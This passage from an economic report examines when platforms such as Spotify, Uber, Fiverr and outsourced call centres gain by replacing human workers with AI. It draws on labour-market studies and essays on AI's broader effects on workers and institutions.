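Total payments to human musicians rise by 6.7%, even though one group loses more than half its income. If the AI tracks earned only 30% of the normal rate and the service kept the difference, the total would still rise by 7.7%.

Better data could separate these cases. Streaming services would need to publish streams by type of supplier, especially on sleep and study playlists, and the average rate paid to each type. The stream counts would show how many plays had moved from human composers to AI uploaders, and the rates would show whether the service was saving money on those plays. Both could be published as averages without revealing any one supplier's contract.

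Collecting societies could measure the effect on musicians because they know what each member receives. They could compare the later income of members who wrote mostly functional or production music in 2022 with that of pop songwriters in the same society.

Their records would still miss Epidemic Sound's composers, who can't belong to a society, and anyone who works for a flat fee. For them, researchers would need the number of tracks that library companies commission each year and the fees they pay. Researchers would also need to survey the same session players each year about their bookings, because a producer who generates a bass part instead of hiring a player has no booking to record.

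## Does the pattern predict the loss of other kinds of work?

A producer who generates a bass part instead of hiring a player replaces the worker directly, whereas a streaming service is an intermediary that profits when the work goes to a cheaper source. Many other industries have such intermediaries, and the music case helps predict which of them would gain by replacing people with AI. It is much less useful for predicting how many jobs would be lost.

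### The argument in steps

The argument for expecting the same thing elsewhere runs as follows:

1. A company stands between customers and the people who do the work, and it decides who gets the work.
2. The company owes those people less when it uses less of their work.
3. The company can supply a substitute made by AI that costs it less.
4. Customers barely notice the change, so few of them leave.
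5. The workers are too scattered to stop it.
6. The company therefore makes more money by giving the work to AI.
7. Companies usually do what makes them more money.
8. So people will lose work wherever the first five premises hold.

One can check the first five premises in any industry, and mood playlists satisfy all of them when royalty contracts count the cheaper streams. Music only partly supports the seventh premise. Spotify reportedly favoured cheaper music made by people, but nobody has documented a large service filling its playlists with tracks from its own generator. The eighth premise doesn't follow from the others, because a company can give AI a larger share of the work and still need more people if the total amount of work grows fast enough.

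The list also omits the condition that the platform can keep the money it saves, which is easy to overlook because music meets it so readily. A Spotify subscriber pays the same fee whether a composer or a generator made the track. Where customers pay for each job, the price may fall along with the cost.

### Ride-hailing

Uber and Lyft match each rider with a driver and pay the driver by the trip. Suppose a rider pays $20, the driver gets $14, and Uber keeps $6 to cover its costs and profit. If a driverless car company charges Uber $11 for the same trip, Uber keeps $9.

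A driver supplies the car and costs Uber almost nothing between trips, but a robotaxi costs its owner money all day. If a robotaxi costs $165 a day to own, charge, clean and insure, each trip costs $11 at 15 trips a day and $16.50 at ten, compared with $14 for a driver. The cheapest mix is therefore a robotaxi fleet small enough to stay busy all day, with human drivers to cover Friday nights and airport rushes. Drivers would keep some work, but at less regular hours.

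Ehsan (2026) reported in *Uber Is Cutting 10% of Its Workforce* that the company was betting $10 billion on robotaxis that it would never build itself. The 10% cut applies to Uber's employees. Its American drivers are mostly independent contractors, so the figure doesn't measure how many drivers robotaxis have replaced.

Uber has trouble meeting the third condition, supplying the substitute. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, offers its cars only through Uber in Austin and Atlanta. Popa (2026) reported in *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* that Waymo told Uber in July 2026 it would launch its own app in both cities in January 2028. Uber's shares fell by more than 4%. Waymo rides had already disappeared from Uber's app in Phoenix, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Uber is no longer offering Waymo rides in Phoenix*. If a rider opens Waymo's app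 instead, Uber gets neither $6 nor $9. The equivalent in music would be a generator company such as Suno opening a streaming service good enough to take Spotify's subscribers.

This threat has led Uber to lobby for human drivers. For a three-year pilot in New Jersey, it proposed that people drive at least 85% of the trips on any platform offering robotaxis, according to IT之家's *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. Uber could easily meet that rule, but Waymo could not because it has no human drivers. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new robotaxi operators, which it can afford better than a start-up can. A streaming service that removes other people's AI tracks while building its own generator has a similar motive.

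So far, drivers seem to have lost some work where robotaxis operate, and Uber and Lyft have not obviously gained. Gridwise, a company that tracks drivers' earnings, compared Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco with the whole country, using data from early 2024 to the end of 2025. Drivers' trips per hour fell by 5.32% in the five cities and by 2.56% nationwide (Gridwise Analytics, 2026). A driver who used to complete 80 trips a week would complete about four fewer in the same hours at the five-city rate of decline, and about two fewer at the national rate.

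Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever* reports that the platforms' fee rate fell by 17.6% in the same cities, while it rose by 6.9% nationwide. Bonus pay per trip rose by 186% in those cities, compared with 41% nationwide. Uber and Lyft may have been giving up margin to keep drivers and riders, which would mean that competition from robotaxis cost them money. But Gridwise warns that it can't separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in those markets, and local pay rules or insurance costs could also affect the fees.

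Higher bonuses may not make up for fewer trips. A driver whose trips per hour fall by 5.32% must earn 5.6% more per trip to keep the same hourly income. Drivers in Los Angeles have been working less and earning less overall since Waymo arrived, according to Gridwise data (Tidmarsh, 2026, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*), though some may have cut their hours by choice. A drivers' union in Atlanta blames Waymo for lower pay (Landymore, 2026, *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay*), but a union has an interest in saying so. These effects come from small fleets, and Quartz reported that Waymo quadrupled its trips in 2025.

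Riders will almost certainly notice an empty driver's seat, so the fourth condition fails as stated. That hasn't protected drivers, because many riders don't mind. In a survey of 2,000 people in four American states, 48.3% expected driverless cars to become their main ride-hailing option, according to the industry newsletter The Rideshare Guy. Waymo's average price also fell by 3.6% from April 2025, while Uber's rose by 12%. The condition should be that customers stay, which they may do even if they notice the change.

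Some passengers need a driver because they are paying for more than transport, such as help getting from the front door to the car. Leah Kaplan, a researcher quoted in GW Engineering's *How Waymo's Autonomous Taxis May Reshape Rideshare Employment* (2025), pointed out that it is easy to forget the other things a driver provides.

### Freelance marketplaces

Fiverr and Upwork connect clients with freelance writers, designers and programmers, and take a percentage of what the client pays. Fiverr has long taken 20% of each seller's earnings, so a designer who sells a $100 logo gets $80.

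A marketplace doesn't have to pay a designer for an AI logo, but a client won't pay $100 for something a chatbot can make in a minute. If the marketplace sells the AI logo for $11 and spends $1 on making and checking it, it keeps $10, so it needs two AI orders to replace the $20 it would have kept from one human order. The marketplace gains only if AI attracts clients who would never have hired a designer, or if it can keep the price above $21.

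In February 2025 Fiverr launched Fiverr Go, which lets freelancers train an AI model on their own work and sell what it makes. The freelancer sets the price and shares in the income, so the tool is more like Spotify's planned remixes than its cheap mood music. Upwork launched its assistant, Uma, in 2024 to help with tasks such as writing job posts and proposals. Neither tool secretly replaces freelancers with AI, which would be hard to do when the client chooses the freelancer and inspects the work.

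Freelancers also lost work after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) compares Upwork freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected, such as writing and editing, with freelancers in less affected ones. After the release, the first group's monthly jobs fell 2% and its monthly earnings fell 5.2% relative to the second. Freelancers with strong records did no better than the rest.

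*Who Is AI Replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, 2025) studied more than a million job posts on a large freelance platform between 2021 and 2023. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21% relative to posts for jobs that need manual skills. Image generators led to a 17% fall in posts for image work. These larger figures are consistent with Upwork's 2% because job posts measure demand across the whole site, while the Upwork study followed individual freelancers.

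Both studies cover early and much weaker models, so they probably understate the effect of today's tools. In both, clients used other companies' generators, and the marketplaces lost commission on every job that disappeared. The stock-image sites had the same problem. But orders rose on the Chinese site where customers commission artists, probably because the artists could use AI themselves.

### Outsourced customer support

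Banks and shops often pay outsourcing companies, such as Teleperformance and Concentrix, to answer their customers' questions. Whether these companies gain from AI depends on their contracts with clients.

Suppose an outsourcer charges $16 an hour for each agent and spends $11 of that on wages and other costs. Its agents resolve four cases an hour, so it makes $5,000 on 4,000 cases. If the client buys its own AI system, which resolves half the cases, the outsourcer sells half as many hours and makes $2,500.

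A contract that pays $4 per resolved case gives the opposite result. The outsourcer still collects $16,000 for the 4,000 cases. If its own AI resolves half of them at 50 cents each, it spends $1,000 on AI and $5,500 on agents, and keeps $9,500. The agents lose the same amount of work under both contracts. The per-case contract gives the outsourcer an incentive like the one in music, at least until the client notices the margin and asks for a lower price.

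Klarna, a Swedish payments company that relied on outsourced agents, is the best-known test. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer chats in the first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again. Customers with a missing refund are more attentive than people falling asleep to piano music. But Klarna kept the assistant, and models have improved enormously since then, so its retreat is weak evidence about what will happen now.

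| Condition | Mood playlists | Ride-hailing | Freelance marketplaces | Outsourced support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company in the middle controls who gets the work | Yes | Yes | Partly; the client chooses | Yes |
| It owes workers less when it uses them less | Yes, if the contracts count the streams | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it cuts hours |
| It can supply the substitute | Yes | Only through robotaxi companies, which can open their own apps | Partly; clients can use a chatbot | Yes, but so can the client |
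| Few customers would leave | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Depends on how hard the question is |
| Workers are scattered | Yes | Mostly; some have unions | Yes | Less so; they share an employer |
| The customer's price stays the same | Yes | Not necessarily | No | Depends on the contract |

Mood playlists are the only case that meets every condition without a serious exception. Even the drivers have better prospects of organising than composers do, since a 2025 California law lets them form unions and bargain collectively with the app companies.

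### What automation does to the demand for labour

The conditions show when a company would want to replace people. Economists have a separate model of what happens to workers as a whole when it does. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), treat production as a row of tasks, ordered from those easiest for machines to those where people have the greatest advantage. Machines do the tasks up to a point called *I*, and people do the rest, up to the end of the row at *N*. The row always has a length of 1. In the simplest version of the model,

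share of income that goes to workers = *N* − *I*

Suppose *N* is 1 and *I* is 0.3, so that workers get 70% of an income of 100. If automation raises *I* to 0.4, the workers' share falls to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect. Automation also cuts costs, which raises output and the demand for the work that people still do. This is the productivity effect. To keep the workers' total pay at 70, income would have to rise to about 117, since 60% of 117 is 70.

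Output often won't rise that far. If machines do a tenth of the work for 20% less than people did, total costs fall by about 2%. If output also rose by 2%, workers would get 60% of 102, or 61.2. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so technologies" for automation like this, which replaces people while making production only slightly cheaper. Their 2019 example was automated customer service. The saving is smallest when the replaced workers had low wages. A highly productive machine can be better for workers than a mediocre one, because it raises output enough to create demand for labor elsewhere.

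New tasks for people have the opposite effect. If they extend the row to 1.1, workers get 1.1 − 0.4, or 70% again, and their total pay is 71.4. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987 automation reduced American labour demand by 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.35%, making up for only half of the displacement. The data end before generative AI, but they show that automation can reduce labour demand faster than new tasks raise it for decades.

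Robotaxis have created a few new tasks. Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars, according to *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords* (Landymore, 2026). But a fleet needs far fewer cleaners than drivers, because otherwise it wouldn't save any money.

### Is background music "so-so" automation?

In one respect, a background music generator looks like the opposite of a so-so technology, because it replaces a $1,500 commission with a track that costs about $1.

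But most of what the streaming service saves is royalties, not the cost of making music. A piano track with 10 million streams would normally earn about $30,000 in royalties. If the service replaces it with a generated track that it owns and its contracts let it keep the difference, it saves almost all of the $30,000. If $1,500 is a fair measure of the work that went into the original, the economy saves only about $1,500 of labour. The other $28,500 moves from rights holders to the service.

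That makes generated sleep music in effect a so-so technology, with a large gain for one company and a very small gain in output. It also lacks the productivity effect that could help displaced composers. People may take more rides when cars become cheaper, but they won't sleep longer because piano music has become cheaper. Subscribers don't save money, since their fee stays the same. The service may spend its extra profit on engineers or podcasts, which would create jobs, though probably few for pianists.

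The answer is different for music that nobody would have commissioned. If someone generates a song for a friend's birthday, or a soundtrack for a game with 200 players, a new piece of music exists and no composer has lost a fee. In the model, this is close to pure gain. A generator that is a so-so technology when it fills a playlist with a million followers can therefore be useful when it makes music for a single listener.

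### What employment data show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the broadest recent study, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for American employers. It followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and compared the top two-fifths with the bottom three-fifths.

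Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. This left employment in the more exposed occupations 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%.

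The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and less from dismissals. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and part of it predates ChatGPT. It is also smaller in national surveys. Their summary, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), says that discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration.

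Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed. Others have argued that rising interest rates explain the fall in hiring, or that the fall started too early for AI to have caused it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answered both points in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). Their strongest evidence came later that year, as the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

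*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looked for the fall in hiring in the US government's monthly household survey. Relative to workers aged 30 to 49, the monthly rate at which young people without jobs moved into the most exposed occupations barely changed. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than a quarter from the usual rate of about 2.65% a month.

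Danish data allow a more direct test, because they show which workplaces adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including customer support, software development and journalism. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December 2024, then compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't. They found no effect on average earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

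Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This counts against the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and stop hiring graduates. AI could still reduce hiring less directly, if firms hold off hiring because they expect AI to improve, or lose business to competitors that use it. The records also end two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents could finish long tasks on their own.

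Humlum and Vestergaard found some of the new tasks that, in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, can offset work lost to automation. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of AI where employers did nothing to promote it, compared with about 17% where employers did. The tasks included checking AI output and fitting the tools into existing work. Most users who saved time spent it on other parts of their job.

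Neither study provides much evidence about the workers in this report. A composer on a flat fee or an Uber driver isn't on anybody's payroll, and ADP's sample also excludes part-time workers. A company can stop giving work to a contractor without dismissing anyone, so freelancers may lose income well before employees do. The freelance studies found losses within months of ChatGPT's release, while two years of Danish payroll records showed none.

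### Will powerful institutions stop investing in people?

Two widely discussed works extend the argument from single companies to whole societies. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series that Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine published in April 2025, starts from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. A government that lives on income tax gains when its people are educated and productive, while one that lives on oil doesn't need them to be. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most jobs to put every government and large company in the same position as the oil state, because their money would come from AI instead of people. Firms would then stop hiring, and states would cut schools and welfare.

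In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because they need people to run them. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, who then do much of the spending that guides what companies make. If AI does the work, workers receive less of that income and their spending has less influence on production. They argue that this can happen without any AI system seizing power, because firms that hand decisions to AI gain an advantage over firms that refuse.

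Their idea of "anticipatory disinvestment" is the part that can be tested with current data. If people expect a skill to become worthless, they stop learning it and employers stop teaching it, which makes the switch to AI more likely. The number of active artists on the stock-image marketplace fell after the site announced that it would accept AI images, but before the policy took effect. The drop in hiring of young Americans would also fit this idea, though the doubts about its cause apply here too.

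Both works go far beyond the music case. Spotify may not need a particular pianist, but it still needs subscribers with money. Drago and Laine reply that once people stop earning, companies would sell to one another and to the owners of AI. Their argument requires AI to replace nearly all paid work, and the evidence on playlists and stock photographs does not show that it will. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been very fast so far, but the scenarios also require institutions to do little about it for many years.

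The essays' own examples show that similar incentives can lead to very different outcomes. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, about $8,000 a year, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Political scientists cited in *The Intelligence Curse* attribute such differences to how much rulers feared revolt. Norway had a strong democracy before it found oil, and its fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine think that few countries could copy Norway and that AI would make revolts easier to suppress.

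### Three replies

Some people will always want work done by a person. Parents want human teachers, and fans want to see a singer on stage. Drago and Laine answer that this demand is useless if nobody will fund the schools. They are right about public services in their extreme scenario, but their answer doesn't apply while most people have incomes. Today, the demand for human work protects the singer but not the person who writes music for a sleep playlist.

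A second reply is that AI makes workers more productive and therefore more valuable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents and found that an AI assistant helped the agents resolve about 15% more problems per hour, with the largest gains for beginners. But at that rate 87 agents could do the work of 100, and cheaper help doesn't give customers more problems. Greater productivity protects jobs only where lower prices bring in enough new demand, and only until AI can do the whole job. That point is much closer in customer support than in nursing.

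The third reply is that competition limits how much a platform can keep. If Uber saves money with robotaxis, Lyft can do the same and cut its fares, and the saving goes to riders, who spend it on something else that people make. The fall in platform fees in Gridwise's data fits this, though it proves little. But competition doesn't save drivers' jobs, and it may speed up their replacement, because a company that keeps its drivers while rivals offer cheaper rides will lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues rely on this pressure in their argument. Competition is therefore a good objection to the claim that platforms will grow rich on AI, but it does little to weaken the claim that workers will lose out.

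### Why the incentive doesn't give the number of jobs

A company gains from the first job it hands to a cheaper machine as surely as from the thousandth, so the incentive alone doesn't tell us how many will go. That depends on how much of the work AI takes and how much the total grows:

human work left = (1 − AI's share) × (new total ÷ old total)

The shares and growth rates below are invented to show how far the answer can vary.

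| Work | AI's share | Growth in the total | Human work left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rides, with a large fall in fares | 20% | 25% | 100% |
| Rides, with a small fall in fares | 20% | 10% | 88% |
| Customer support | 50% | None | 50% |
| Sleep music | 60% | None | 40% |

The platform could profit in all four rows, even in the first, where drivers have as many trips as before. The formula counts trips or tracks and leaves out pay, which may fall even when the amount of work doesn't. It also leaves out jobs that appear elsewhere when customers spend the money they save.

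Work can also disappear when platforms have no incentive to replace it. Freelance writers and stock photographers lost orders to generators that the marketplaces didn't own, and the marketplaces often lost money too. Someone looking for companies that profit from replacing people would have missed both groups but found the composers of sleep music, whose total losses are probably much smaller because few people ever made a living from it.
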